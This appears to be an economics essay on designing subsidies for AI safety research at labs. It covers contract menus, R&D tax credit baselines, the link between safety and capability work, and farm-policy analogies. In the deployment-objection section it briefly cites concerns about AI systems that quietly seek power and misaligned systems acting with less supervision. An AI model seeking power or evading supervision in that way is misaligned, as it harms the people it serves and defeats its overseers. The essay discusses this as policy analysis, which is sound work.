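When there are several labs, a flat subsidy can also add tests at a lower total cost than getting them all from one lab. Suppose two labs sell the same tests at $100 each, and the qth test costs the first lab $q to run and the second lab $2q. Without a subsidy, they run 100 and 50 tests. A flat subsidy of $20 per test raises the numbers to 120 and 60, and the 30 added tests cost the labs $300 more than customers pay for them. If the funder instead got all 30 from the second lab, that extra cost would be $900,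 because the lab's costs would rise to $160 for the last test. Getting all 30 from the first lab would bring the extra cost to $450.

The flat rate is cheaper because each lab adds tests until its last one costs $120. If the marginal costs were $110 at one lab and $130 at the other, moving a test from the second to the first would save $20. A single rate removes such differences even if the funder doesn't know either lab's costs. The funder may still prefer one lab over the other because of the effect on a race between them.

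This argument supports a single rate, but an incremental subsidy can have one too. If the funder knows both baselines and pays $20 for each test above them, the labs still add 20 and 10 tests, and the bill falls from $3,600 to $600. However, a funder who negotiates a baseline with each lab will probably end up negotiating the rate as well.

### Letting labs choose from a menu of contracts

A lab usually knows its costs better than the funder does. The funder can offer several contracts, each with a quantity of research and a total payment, designed so that every lab does best by choosing the one meant for a lab with its costs.

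*Efficient agri-environmental policy design for jointly produced multiple environmental goods* (Havlik, Tidball and colleagues, 2006) analyses such menus for farms. In its model, a government pays farmers to manage land in ways that protect nature. Farms with productive land lose more income by agreeing, but the government either cannot tell which farms those are or cannot act on that information. With full information, it would ask less productive farms to enrol more land, until the last hectare enrolled cost the same on every farm. A uniform payment also equalises that cost, but it pays many farms more than their costs. A menu is a compromise between the full-information policy and the uniform payment.

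In a hypothetical example, two labs can do research that neither could sell, at marginal costs of q and 2q. The funder wants 30 units in total and knows that one lab is cheaper, but not which.

1. With full information, the funder would buy 20 units from the cheaper lab for $200 and 10 from the other for $100. These payments just cover the labs' costs.
2. If the funder offers both contracts openly, the cheaper lab takes the small one. Ten units cost it only $50, so it makes a $50 profit, while the large contract would bring it none.
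3. The funder therefore raises the payment for 20 units to $250. The cheaper lab now makes $50 either way, and a slightly higher payment settles the matter. The other lab stays with the small contract, since 20 units would cost it $400. The total is $350.
4. The funder can save a little more by shrinking the small contract, which makes it less tempting. The cheapest menu is 7.5 units for $56.25 and 22.5 units for $281.25, a total of $337.50.

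A flat rate of $20 per unit would buy the same 30 units for $600. The menu's last step moves work away from the cheapest division between the labs, which raises their combined costs from $300 to about $309. The funder accepts this because it pays the labs less profit.

A menu of subsidies works less well when labs hide how many tests they would run unaided. Of the two labs that sell tests at $100, the first would run 100 unaided and the second would run 50. The funder might offer $20 for each test above 100, or a lower rate for each test above 50. The first lab will switch to the second offer once that rate exceeds about $3.85, because it would be paid for 50 tests it was going to run anyway. To prevent this, the funder has to keep the rate so low that the second lab gets a very weak incentive.

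When a lab picks the large contract from the menu, the funder also learns that the lab's costs are low and can offer less next time. A lab that foresees this may take the small contract from the start. The funder can reduce the problem by committing to the same terms for several years.

Havlik and colleagues found that in some cases a government spends less, and farmers' hidden costs matter less, if it requires farmers to enrol all their eligible land instead of letting them choose a part. A funder could similarly ask a lab to put its whole safety programme under one contract. The farm result depends on a particular cost function, which the researchers tested with figures for cattle farms in the Czech Republic, so it is only a reason to try the idea with labs.

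### How the US research credit lost its baseline

Governments have decades of experience with a similar choice in tax credits for research and development (R&D). Many let companies subtract part of their R&D spending from their tax bill. A volume-based credit applies to all R&D spending, like a flat subsidy. An incremental credit applies only to spending above a base amount, which acts as a baseline.

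The United States introduced an incremental credit in 1981. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) traces how the base changed. At first the credit was 25 percent of a company's research spending above a base, which was its average research spending over the previous three years. An extra dollar of research therefore raised the base by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years. For a company that stayed above its base, the later losses cancelled the original credit, except that the company got the money sooner. A company below its base received nothing for the extra dollar and still faced a higher base later. Rao and Simcoe, in *Tax Incentives for Research & Development*, note that some companies had negative credit rates, so the policy discouraged the research it was supposed to support.

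In 1989 Congress replaced the moving average with a base that companies could no longer influence through their research spending. The new base was a company's ratio of research spending to sales between 1984 and 1988, multiplied by its average sales over the previous four years. This removed the perverse incentive, but the old ratio became less relevant as companies merged or changed their business.

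A minimum base caused a further problem. The base for this regular credit, which now has a rate of 20 percent, cannot be less than half of the company's current research spending. The Congressional Research Service finds that this minimum applies to nearly all companies that use the regular credit. Such a company gets 20 percent of half its research spending, or 10 percent of the total. This minimum weakens the incentive because each extra dollar of research raises the base by 50 cents. A base fixed at half of some past year's spending would also have reduced the government's bill, but without weakening the incentive.

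Companies can instead choose a simplified credit of 14 percent on research spending above half of their average for the past three years. This brings back the moving average, so an extra dollar spent today raises the base by about 17 cents in each of the next three years, which reduces the effective rate to about 8 percent. According to Rao and Simcoe, companies claimed the simplified credit for 69 percent of qualifying research in 2013. Only 3 percent of qualifying research came from companies on the regular credit whose base was above the minimum.

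The Congressional Research Service puts the effective rate across both versions of the credit at 8.2 percent. It concludes that the credit targets additional research no better than a flat credit would, and that a flat credit at about that rate would have roughly the same cost and effect. The United States has therefore kept the paperwork of an incremental subsidy without getting much of the saving.

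A moving average is a poor baseline for a lab that will apply again, because it penalises growth in safety research. A fixed historical ratio avoids this problem but can go out of date, and AI labs change faster than manufacturers did in the 1980s. One compromise is for the funder and the lab to agree on a baseline for each year of a two- or three-year contract before it begins, and not to change it whatever the lab spends.

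### Evidence on flat and incremental credits

Most countries have moved towards volume-based credits. Canada pays 15 percent on eligible research, and 35 percent on the first $3 million. France pays 30 percent on up to €100 million. Rao and Simcoe think such credits are easier for companies to understand and for governments to run, but costly because they cover research regardless of past spending.

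Both kinds of credit seem to increase research. *Fiscal Incentives for Business R&D*, a review of more than 20 studies from 12 countries, found positive effects for each. *How does the evolution of R&D tax incentives schemes impact their effectiveness?* (Blandinières and Steinbrenner, 2021) compared the two, using 227 estimates from 21 studies that relate research spending to its after-tax cost and 502 estimates from 28 studies that compare, for example, companies with and without a credit. Incremental credits showed stronger effects than volume-based credits or mixtures of the two. Volume-based credits and mixtures did have a significant effect when they favoured small and medium-sized companies.

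That comparison has two weaknesses. First, the type of credit is closely tied to the country and decade. For example, most of the estimates for incremental credits in the group of 227 come from the United States, while many of the volume-based estimates in the other group come from Britain. Second, Blandinières and Steinbrenner had to convert very different results to a common scale. That scale measures how strongly credits and research are correlated, not how much research a dollar buys. Their finding fits the theory, but a funder can't use it to estimate how much an incremental design would save.

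Incremental credits also attract fewer companies. *How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025) linked research surveys to tax records and found that typically fewer than half of eligible companies claimed the relief. The share was 9 percentage points lower for incremental credits, after allowing for differences such as the subsidy rate and company size, though the incremental design may not be the cause. Lower take-up would also matter less for AI safety, because a large lab can afford accountants to handle the claim and a funder can contact the few relevant labs directly.

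### How much research a dollar buys

Economists measure the effect of a research credit in two ways. One is the price elasticity, as in the earlier comparison of a grant with a match. The other is additionality, which here means the dollars of extra research for each dollar of tax relief. For a flat credit, Appelt and colleagues connect them with the formula

additionality = e/(1 − s(1 − e))

where e is the elasticity, written as a positive number, and s is now the share of the last dollar of research that the government pays. With s at 20 percent, an elasticity of 0.5 means that a dollar of relief adds about 60 cents of research. An elasticity of 2 means that it adds about $1.70.

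Rao and Simcoe list several studies of individual companies, whose results differ widely. Hall (1993) and Rao (2016) studied the first decade of the US credit. Guceri and Liu (2019) and Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2023) both used a 2008 British reform that let somewhat larger companies claim a more generous rate. Guceri and Liu compared changes in research at companies affected by the reform with changes at other companies, while Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared companies just above and just below the size limit. Lokshin and Mohnen (2012) studied Dutch companies, and Mulkay and Mairesse (2013) studied French ones.

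| Study | Companies | Elasticity | Extra research per dollar of relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | About 1,000 US manufacturers, 1980–1991 | 1.0 to 1.5 | $2.00 |
| Rao | US corporate tax returns, 1981–1991 | 2.0 | $1.80 |
| Guceri and Liu | About 3,000 British companies, 2002–2011 | 1.6 | Small $1.50, large $1.00 |
| Dechezleprêtre and colleagues | 5,700 British companies | 4.1 | $2.30 |
| Lokshin and Mohnen | About 150 Dutch companies, 1996–2004 | 0.6 to 0.8 | Small $3.20, large $0.80 |
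| Mulkay and Mairesse | 2,782 French companies, 1996–2007 | 0.4 | $0.70 |

Most of the high figures come from samples made up mainly of small companies, whereas large companies do most of the research. To measure the difference between small and large companies, Appelt and colleagues grouped companies by country, industry and size, and tracked how each group's research changed when the tax rules did. Their main sample runs from 2000 to 2021 and covers 14 countries, three of which had no research credit. A company's credit rate can depend on how much research it does, which could confuse cause and effect. To isolate the rate changes that came from new rules, they calculated what each company would have received if its research had stayed the same.

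The elasticity was 1.3 for companies with 10 to 49 employees and 1.0 for those with 50 to 249. For larger companies it was 0.3, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and for large companies with an unusually high share of staff in research it was essentially zero. Large companies made up about 12 percent of the companies doing research but received about half of the tax relief, so on average a dollar of relief added only about 60 cents of research.

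*The impact of R&D tax incentives* (2023), an earlier OECD report from the same project, estimated that a dollar of tax relief added $1.62 of research spending at small companies, $1.42 at medium-sized ones and $0.35 at large ones. The last figure is imprecise, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −$0.20 to $0.83. Once the OECD accounted for how much research companies initially did, those with fewer employees no longer responded more strongly. A dollar of relief added $0.28 in groups where the average company initially spent over $2 million a year on research, and $1.84 in groups where the average was under $400,000.

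A subsidy can be worthwhile even if it adds little research per dollar. In an example from Rao and Simcoe, a $10 project brings the company $4 and society $20. A $6 credit would be worth paying, although it would add only $1.67 of research per dollar even if nobody else received it. The $20 could still justify the cost if most of the credit went to projects that would have happened anyway. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the US credit should be 14 percent if research is worth twice as much to society as to the company, and 21 percent if it is worth four times as much. But it sets the rate so that private returns match social returns, a rule that applies when L is zero. When funds are costly, L is above zero and the best flat rate would be lower.

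A leading AI lab resembles the companies that responded least, since it is large and research is its main business, so the earlier 25-cent match on $400 million of safety spending looks less cost-effective. With an elasticity of 0.3 instead of 0.5, the match would cost about $86 million and add about $28 million of research, or $3.09 per added dollar instead of $1.89. With an elasticity of zero, the funder would pay $80 million for no extra research.

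A real lab could respond more than this. Some AI labs are young, and Appelt and colleagues found larger effects where companies were younger, probably because young companies find it harder to borrow. Unlike a general research credit, a safety subsidy also lets a lab respond by moving people from capability to safety, which may be easier than expanding its research as a whole, or by relabelling capability work as safety.

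A baseline would help even if it were inaccurate. Suppose the elasticity is 0.3 and the funder matches only spending above the true baseline of $400 million. The lab faces the same price for each extra dollar of safety research as under the flat match, so it still adds about $28 million, but the funder pays only about $5.5 million, or 20 cents per added dollar. If the funder sets the baseline 10 percent too low, at $360 million, the cost rises to 49 cents. Even with a baseline at half the true level, the cost would be $1.64 per added dollar, a little over half that of the flat match, provided the lab cannot lower the baseline further by spending less.

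## Work out how safety and capability are joined

In the chatbot example, every test benefited both customers and outsiders, and the lab couldn't supply one benefit without the other. Labs often have more choice. A lab may be able to run a safety project with or without making its models more capable, and a funder's payment can affect which it picks.

### Fixed and variable proportions

Two outputs come in fixed proportions if every unit of work yields the same mix of them. *Multifunctional Agriculture and Domestic/International Policy Choice* (Blandford and Boisvert, 2002) gives the classic example of sheep, which yield wool and mutton.

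Suppose each month of a training project yields one unit of safety and k units of capability. If a funder offers either $10 per unit of safety or $10 per month of work, the lab earns the same amount per month and does the same amount of work, so paying specifically for safety output achieves nothing. The funder only has to decide whether the whole month is worth paying for. If a unit of safety is worth v to outsiders and a unit of capability does them harm h, the month is worth v − kh to them. For illustration, if v is $10 and h is $30, outsiders benefit only if the project yields less than a third of a unit of capability per unit of safety.

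Proportions are variable if the producer can change the mix of outputs. Blandford and Boisvert think farming's unpriced outputs are extremely unlikely to come in fixed proportions with food. A farmer who puts more fertiliser on a field increases both the harvest and the nitrate leaching into the water, but spreading the same fertiliser over more land increases the harvest while reducing the leaching. A lab has a similar choice when it instructs the people who rate its model's answers.

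*Multifunctionality, Agricultural Policy, and Environmental Policy* (Abler 2004) distinguishes several reasons why outputs are linked. Some links are technical, such as the biology that makes cattle manure give off methane. Others are economic and arise because the outputs share inputs. A pasture can feed cattle and please walkers at the same time without either use leaving less of it for the other, but a farmer has to divide the working day between tasks.

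Safety and capability research compete for researchers' time, and in Gan's model they also share one stock of compute with customers. More safety work therefore leaves less time and compute for capability work. But a discovery about how models learn can serve both. *AI acceleration from a safety perspective*, a forum post, gives the example of researchers who accidentally develop more efficient training techniques while working on alignment, which reduces the resources that capability work needs.

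A lab can't hire specialists or build data centres quickly, so a new safety project will mostly compete with capability research in its first few months. If the project succeeds, its findings may then help capability research for years.

### A model with two outputs

Let S be the lab's safety effort and C its capability effort. Suppose that together they cost

½S² + ½C² + gSC

where g is between −1 and 1. The first two terms make each kind of work more expensive as the lab does more of it. The third term links them. The marginal cost of safety is S + gC and the marginal cost of capability is C + gS. If g is positive, the two compete for staff and compute, so more of one raises the cost of the other. If g is negative, each makes the other cheaper.

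Let a be what the lab receives for a unit of safety and b what it receives for a unit of capability, including any money from the funder. The lab again does each kind of work until its marginal cost equals what it brings in:

S + gC = a

C + gS = b

As long as the lab does some of both, the solution is

S = (a − gb)/(1 − g²)

C = (b − ga)/(1 − g²)

Paying an extra dollar per unit of safety therefore raises S by 1/(1 − g²) and changes C by −g/(1 − g²). Paying an extra dollar per unit of either safety or capability raises both S and C by 1/(1 + g).

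In the illustration below, customers pay $80 for a unit of safety and $100 for a unit of capability, and the funder offers $15.

| | Safety, g = 0.5 | Capability, g = 0.5 | Safety, g = −0.5 | Capability, g = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 40 | 80 | 173 | 187 |
| $15 per unit of safety | 60 | 70 | 193 | 197 |
| $15 per unit of both | 50 | 90 | 203 | 217 |

The payment for safety adds 20 units of safety at either value of g, but it removes 10 units of capability if the two kinds of work compete and adds 10 if they help each other.

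The flat payment, which resembles a tax credit for all research, adds 10 units of safety if safety and capability compete and 30 if they help each other. A funder who measured only safety might therefore prefer it when g is negative. But it also adds 30 units of capability, and when h is larger than v, outsiders are worse off. In this model, a flat payment on both can benefit society only if v is larger than h, whatever the value of g.

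### How much to pay for safety

In the chatbot example, v was the value of a test to outsiders minus any harm from faster capability. Here v is the value of the safety alone, and h is the harm from a unit of capability. The lab pays nothing for that harm.

Suppose the funder can pay for safety but has no other way to influence the lab. At a payment of t per unit, the lab's last unit of safety costs t more than customers pay for it. Each added unit is worth v to outsiders, but it also changes capability by −g units, which changes the harm by −gh. The funder should raise the payment until these effects balance:

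v + gh − t = 0

The best payment is therefore v + gh.

If a unit of safety is worth $10 in itself (v), a unit of capability research does $30 of harm (h), and each added unit of safety draws half a unit of effort away from capability research (g = 0.5), the funder should pay $25 per added unit, which is $10 for the safety and $15 for the harm prevented.

With g at −0.5, each added unit of safety is still worth $10, but it brings half a unit of capability that does $15 of harm. The best payment is therefore −$5, so the funder should pay nothing. A payment of $10, equal to the value of the safety, would leave society about $133 worse off in this example. The payment starts to do harm when g falls below −v/h, which is −⅓ here.

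If the funder's money has an extra cost of L per dollar, the best payment for work above a baseline falls to (v + gh)/(1 + 2L), or zero if v + gh is negative. With L at 0.3 and g at 0.5, the best payment is about $15.60, compared with $25 when there is no extra cost. The extra cost lowers the best payment but doesn't reduce it to zero if v + gh is positive.

The sign of h matters as much as the sign of g. Someone who thinks faster capability progress benefits outsiders, for example through new medicines, would use a negative h. With h at −$10 and g at −0.5, the best payment is $15, because the added capability now counts as a benefit. Two funders who agree about how a project affects capability can therefore disagree about whether to pay for it.

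To use the rule, a funder also needs to estimate g by measuring how much capability a safety project brings with it. The funder can't work out g from the lab's budget, since the lab's overall growth may be raising both safety and capability spending each year.

### Add a charge on capability

A government can also charge the lab for the harm that capability does. If it charges τ per unit, the lab already takes that much of the harm into account, and only h − τ remains. The best payment for safety becomes

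v + g(h − τ)

When the charge equals h, the second term disappears and the best payment is v, whatever the value of g. The safety payment may still lead the lab to do more capability research, but the lab now pays for all the harm from each extra unit, so it adds a unit only if the unit is worth more to its customers than its total cost to everyone.

With g at −0.5, a $10 charge raises the best safety payment from −$5 to zero, a $15 charge raises it to $2.50, and a $30 charge raises it to the full $10. The next table compares society's gain under different policies, using the same illustrative prices and ignoring the cost of funds.

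| Policy | Gain if g = 0.5 | Gain if g = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 payment for safety | $267 | −$133 |
| Best payment for safety, with no charge | $417 | $0 |
| $10 payment for safety and $30 charge on capability | $867 | $467 |

When g is −0.5, the combined policy reduces safety research from 173 units to 167, because the charge shrinks the capability research that made safety cheaper. Society still gains because capability falls from 187 units to 153, but a funder who judged the policy by the amount of safety research would think it had failed.

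Blandford and Boisvert connect this to the economist Jan Tinbergen's principle that a government needs at least as many policy instruments as it has objectives. A single payment can't set both safety and capability at the right level except by luck.

A government can't observe a "unit of capability", so it would have to charge for something else or regulate. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) simulates several rules for slowing AI development, including a ceiling on risk and a minimum amount of compute for safety research. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as the model's main estimate, the ceiling raises the chance of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points, while the compute minimum lowers it by 15.3 points. The ceiling raises the risk because development has to slow down so much, and a low risk that lasts for years can add up to more than a higher risk that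 soon ends. For example, a risk of 1 percent a month for five years comes to about 45 percent, while 2 percent a month for one year comes to about 22 percent. Under one set of assumptions about the danger, the compute minimum also raises risk if safety research is a hundredth as productive as estimated.

The effect of a safety rule also depends on who has to obey it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models the companies that create general-purpose AI and the specialists that adapt it. In this model, weak rules that apply only to the specialists can make the technology less safe. Suitably strong rules for both groups can improve safety and performance, and can also benefit the companies, because each group can rely on the other to contribute. A government that wants to offset the harm from a lab's capability research should therefore be wary of regulating only the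 lab's customers.

Tsoy points out that audits and fines need no extra public funds but reduce the profits from using AI, which might slow its adoption. Slower adoption is a drawback if h is negative but may be a benefit if h is positive.

A philanthropist can avoid projects in which safety and capability strongly help each other, or make a grant conditional on limits to the related capability work, but can't levy a charge or impose an audit.

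### The deployment objection

Some people in AI safety argue that safety research can raise risk even if it contributes nothing to capability research. A company may hold back a model with obvious faults. If researchers fix those faults, the company may release the model while more dangerous faults remain.

Companies have reasons to be careful. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that the faults behind the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft cost an estimated $20 billion directly, plus tens of billions more in cancelled orders. An AI system that constantly misbehaved would be similarly hard to sell. The essay's greater concern is therefore systems that behave well enough to look attractive but seek power in ways nobody intended, rather than systems that behave too badly to be useful.

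*Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this to advise on which research to do. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, so they are unlikely to allow a release until it appears solved. An illegible problem is obscure or commonly overlooked, so they may allow a release without a solution. Solving legible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. The post concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for reducing existential risk, and that the most important task is to make illegible problems legible.

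The objection depends on whether companies wait for known faults to be fixed before they release a model. Imagine a model with a visible fault and a hidden one. Researchers will take four years to fix the visible fault, or two years with a grant. The chance that someone has solved the hidden fault rises from zero by 12.5 percentage points a year. If the company waits for the visible fault to be fixed, the grant raises the chance of a release with the hidden fault from 50 percent to 75 percent. If the company would release the model after two years anyway, the grant removes the visible fault without changing the chance that the hidden one remains.

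Several people who replied to the post doubted that they do. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Others expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if they knew it had a 20 percent chance of failing catastrophically.

More recent events give the objection some support. Inc. Russia reported that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. In November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that the companies could safely release their strongest models, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. At least some releases now depend on safety work, so a grant for that work could lead to an earlier release. But Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside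 the company does not make it safe. If a lab already uses a dangerous model for its own research, safety work can reduce that danger immediately, regardless of when the lab releases it.

Another reply is that progress on legible problems may be necessary for progress on the others. In a version of this argument that the LessWrong post attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, researchers may need to align today's models, for example with human feedback, before they can learn to align much more capable ones. According to the post, this could justify some work on legible problems, but less legible problems might still be safer and more valuable to study.

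One reader was suspicious of arguments that an improvement is bad because other people will respond badly to it, and cited the standard reply that "good things are good", without necessarily endorsing it. The post's author replied that capability researchers could use the same rule to defend their own work, since almost everyone eventually wants AI that is both safe and highly capable. The rule doesn't settle the matter for a funder, who still has to predict how the lab will respond.

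*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses risk compensation in a race between two states to develop a risky technology. Risk compensation is the effect that leads some drivers to go faster in safer cars. The states' knowledge grows over time, and in each period a state can wait, deploy a more capable version of the technology, or deploy a safer one. Deploying the more capable version improves a state's chance of winning the race, but it also raises the chance of a disaster, which would hurt the rival state too. Better safety knowledge makes any given version less dangerous, but it can also lead a state to deploy a more dangerous version than before.

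Suppose a state can deploy a cautious version with a 4 percent chance of disaster or a bold version with a 20 percent chance, and will choose the bold one once its risk falls below 10 percent. Research that cuts the bold version's risk to 9 percent raises the actual risk from 4 percent to 9 percent. Further research that cuts it to 3 percent leaves everyone safer than at the start. Stafford and colleagues find more generally that safety improvements can increase total risk at first, but that past a certain level every further improvement reduces it.

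This differs from moral hazard, in which people take more risks because someone else will bear the harm. Here the state still suffers from a disaster but thinks one is less likely. The result gives a funder reason to worry most about a modest grant that does just enough to make a dangerous release acceptable. The objection applies less to a grant for a system already in use, or for enough research to get well past the danger point.

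Safety can also encourage deployment by raising the access fees that a lab can charge, as in Tsoy's model. To include this in the two-output model, suppose customers pay an extra kSC because safety makes capability more valuable to them. This revenue has the same form as the link between the costs, so g − k replaces g, and the best safety payment becomes v + (g − k)h. With g at 0.2 and k at 0.7, the two kinds of work compete slightly for staff and compute, but the best payment is still −$5. A funder who looks only at how a lab divides its researchers between them would miss the effect of safety on revenue.

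Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, because a system that reliably does what people want also does so for people who want to cause harm. They think some approaches avoid this in principle, and they recommend techniques such as AI control and robustness, along with good governance. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that people can deliberately misuse alignment methods but opposes a halt to alignment research. It cites reported suicides linked to poorly aligned chatbots, the help criminals could get from models without safeguards, and the greater damage misaligned systems could do as they act with less supervision.

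These arguments justify checking what a project would allow a lab to release or sell, but not refusing to fund safety research in general. The harm occurs only if the lab is waiting for that particular research and a serious problem remains afterwards.

### What farm policy shows

For decades, governments have tried to buy landscapes and other public goods that are by-products of farming. Japan, South Korea, Norway, Switzerland and the European Union have argued that subsidizing farm products is the most efficient way to secure them. A funder who gives a lab general support in the hope of getting more safety research relies on the same reasoning.

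Abler concludes that price supports and other output subsidies are not a good way to maintain farm landscapes. Landscapes depend on how farmers use land and on features such as hedges, barns and stone walls, not on how much food they harvest. When prices rise, farmers produce more mainly by buying more inputs such as fertiliser, because the amount of farmland changes little. Since 1960, farm output has grown in virtually every US state while farmland has shrunk in every one. Environmental harms are more closely tied to output. Price supports do little for the landscape but add a lot of pollution, because they encourage farmers to use more fertiliser and pesticide, irrigate more and farm environmentally sensitive land.

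New Zealand ended almost all its farm subsidies in the 1980s. Its farmland shrank only slightly, as some poor land became forest or returned to native bush. This suggests that the subsidies had preserved little farmland, though Abler notes that the result might not hold in Europe or the United States.

*Multifunctionality and Optimal Environmental Policies for Agriculture in an Open Economy* (Peterson, Boisvert and de Gorter, 1999) estimated what a better policy would look like by comparing a tax on farm chemicals, a subsidy for land and a combination of the two. Its model of US farming included two side effects, a landscape worth $5 an acre and health costs of $3.5 billion a year from the chemicals.

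| | Land subsidy per acre | Chemical tax per pound | Farmland, million acres | Health costs, billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | $0 | $0 | 975 | $3.50 |
| Tax only | $0 | $0.13 | 967 | $2.56 |
| Subsidy only | $5.00 | $0 | 983 | $3.52 |
| Both | $7.67 | $0.13 | 979 | $2.61 |

Only the combination of the two policies improved both side effects. Each policy alone worsened the one it didn't target. The tax made farming less profitable, so farmland shrank. The subsidy brought more land into farming, which increased chemical use.

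The best land subsidy was about 50 percent higher than the value of the landscape. An extra acre provides $5 of landscape and also reduces health costs by $2.67, because farmers can spread the same chemicals more thinly, and the subsidy pays them for both. This is the same reasoning as in the v + gh rule with g positive, where the payment for one output includes its effect on the other.

However, the land subsidy stays above $5 even with the chemical tax in place, whereas the best safety payment falls to v once the government charges for all the harm from capability. The subsidy stays higher because Peterson and colleagues assume that the government can't measure pollution directly, so it taxes chemicals instead. Farmers then pay the same tax on a pound of chemicals whether they spread it thinly or thickly, and the land subsidy has to correct for this. If the government could tax the pollution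 itself, the best land subsidy would be exactly $5.

A charge on compute would cause a similar problem at a lab, because safety research uses compute too. If the charge added $4 to the cost of a unit of safety research, the government would have to raise the safety payment by $4 or exempt the compute used for that research.

The best farm subsidy depends heavily on the value of the side effects. It runs from $2.68 to $12.67 an acre across the range of environmental estimates that Peterson and colleagues considered, but only from $7.04 to $7.81 when they change their assumptions about domestic demand, supply and production. Similarly, a funder of AI research may learn more from better estimates of v and h than from a more detailed model of the lab's costs.

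A separate study, *Optimal Taxation with Joint Production of Agriculture and Rural Amenities*, reaches a compatible result. The best policy taxes the farm product and subsidises the land and labour that go into it. Presumably the tax stops the cheaper inputs from causing farmers to produce too much food. The study finds that only a wish to move income from consumers to farmers can explain a subsidy for the product itself.

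Governments can also use environmental policy to gain an advantage in trade. In the model of Peterson and colleagues, the United States could raise world farm prices by about 9 percent by taxing chemicals at $0.29 a pound and replacing the land subsidy with a charge of $7.38 an acre. Importing countries have the opposite incentive, to subsidise land too much. A government that wants its AI industry to lead might likewise describe general support for its labs as safety funding.

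Targeted policies cost more to run. Abler reports that administration takes about 1 to 5 percent of the budget for traditional farm support, compared with about 5 to nearly 50 percent for environmental programmes. Paying farmers by the acre or the tonne is easier than checking how they look after a meadow. Part of the gap may also exist because environmental programmes are small and spread their fixed costs over fewer farms. English programmes also became cheaper to run as officials gained experience.

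These costs weaken Tinbergen's principle, because one slightly inaccurate policy can be better than two accurate but expensive ones. The argument does little to justify price supports, which generally make pollution worse. For a funder of AI safety, it suggests that a cheap flat payment can be sensible for projects that add little capability, and that the cost of careful targeting is easier to justify when h is large.

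### When to buy safety separately

A funder can also pay someone other than a lab. If g is −0.5, v is $10 and h is $30, an extra unit of safety from the lab leaves outsiders $5 worse off even if the lab charges nothing. The same unit from an organisation that does no capability work is worth buying for up to $10.

In *Multifonctionality and non-agricultural supply of public goods*, Le Cotty and Voituriez (2004) study when this kind of separation makes sense in farming, comparing paying farmers for a public good with providing it outside farming. They assume that the savings from joint production shrink as land becomes scarce. Separate provision then costs more than farm policy when production is low and society wants little of the public good. As either grows, the advantage of using farmers weakens. Similarly, a lab may be the cheapest place for a few safety projects that use its existing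 models and staff, but not for a large programme that competes with its other work for the same people.

Blandford and Boisvert suggest paying for the public good and letting the landowner decide how to produce it. For example, a payment for open space could go to a farm, a wood or a golf course as long as the public had access. They also describe how a high enough payment can make it more profitable to produce crops and conservation on separate land. Their example is the US Conservation Reserve Program, which pays farmers to move land from production to conservation.

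In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues for doing AI safety work outside the leading labs. He says that safety work inside them sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to release, and that it does not slow the race enough. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal that aims to build AI that is safe by design. In October 2026 the governments of Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to its work. Bengio concedes that people inside the labs have access to far more information and resources than the public does, which is the main advantage of doing safety and capability work in the same lab.

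Moving the research to an outside organisation breaks its link with capability if the link comes from the lab's own staff or from the lab's freedom to apply the results as it likes. If the link comes from the knowledge itself, and the outside organisation publishes it, labs can still use it to build more capable models. LawZero also intends to build AI systems, so its work could advance capability. A funder should therefore estimate g for the outside project instead of assuming it is zero.

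### Where labs differ from farms

The advice to subsidise the input most closely tied to the public good is sound in principle, but it is much harder to follow at an AI lab than on a farm. A government can subsidise farmland because it can count the acres, and because an acre provides landscape whatever the farmer intends. No input at a lab works this way. A chip that runs safety tests can later train a stronger model, and a researcher can describe the same experiment as safety work or capability work.

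The farm results also depend on farmland responding only slightly to prices, which is why a price support brings so little extra landscape. Labs can move researchers and chips between projects within weeks, so a payment could change the mix of their work much faster, for better or worse.

The main harms of farming come from how farmers produce food rather than from the food, so a government can tax chemicals and still leave people with plenty to eat. With AI, the harm may come from the product itself, because the ability that makes a model valuable to a biologist could also help someone design a weapon. A charge on that harm would also fall on what makes the model valuable.

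The harms are also harder to measure for AI. Peterson and colleagues used surveys of what households would pay for cleaner water, along with estimates of the cost of pesticide poisonings, to put the health costs between $2 billion and $5 billion a year. No comparable data exist for an AI catastrophe, and experts disagree about whether faster capability progress is harmful on balance. Under the v + gh rule, an error in h can change a payment from helpful to harmful, whereas for US farmland it changed only the size of the subsidy.

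Farm agencies must deal with huge numbers of farms, many of which supply little of what the public wants. Funders of AI safety have an advantage here because only a few labs build the most capable models. A funder can therefore study each lab closely and judge individual projects by how much capability they are likely to bring.

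## Define safety research and check that it was done

A payment for safety research gives a lab a reason to call more of its work safety research. Suppose, for illustration, that a funder pays 30 percent of a lab's safety spending above its baseline. The lab reports $100 million of added spending and receives $30 million. If $40 million of that spending is capability work under a new name, the funder has bought only $60 million of added safety research, at 50 cents per real dollar instead of 30. With a subsidy rate of s and a renamed share of r, the cost per real dollar is

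s/(1 − r)

At a renamed share of 70 percent, the funder pays a full dollar for each dollar of real research.

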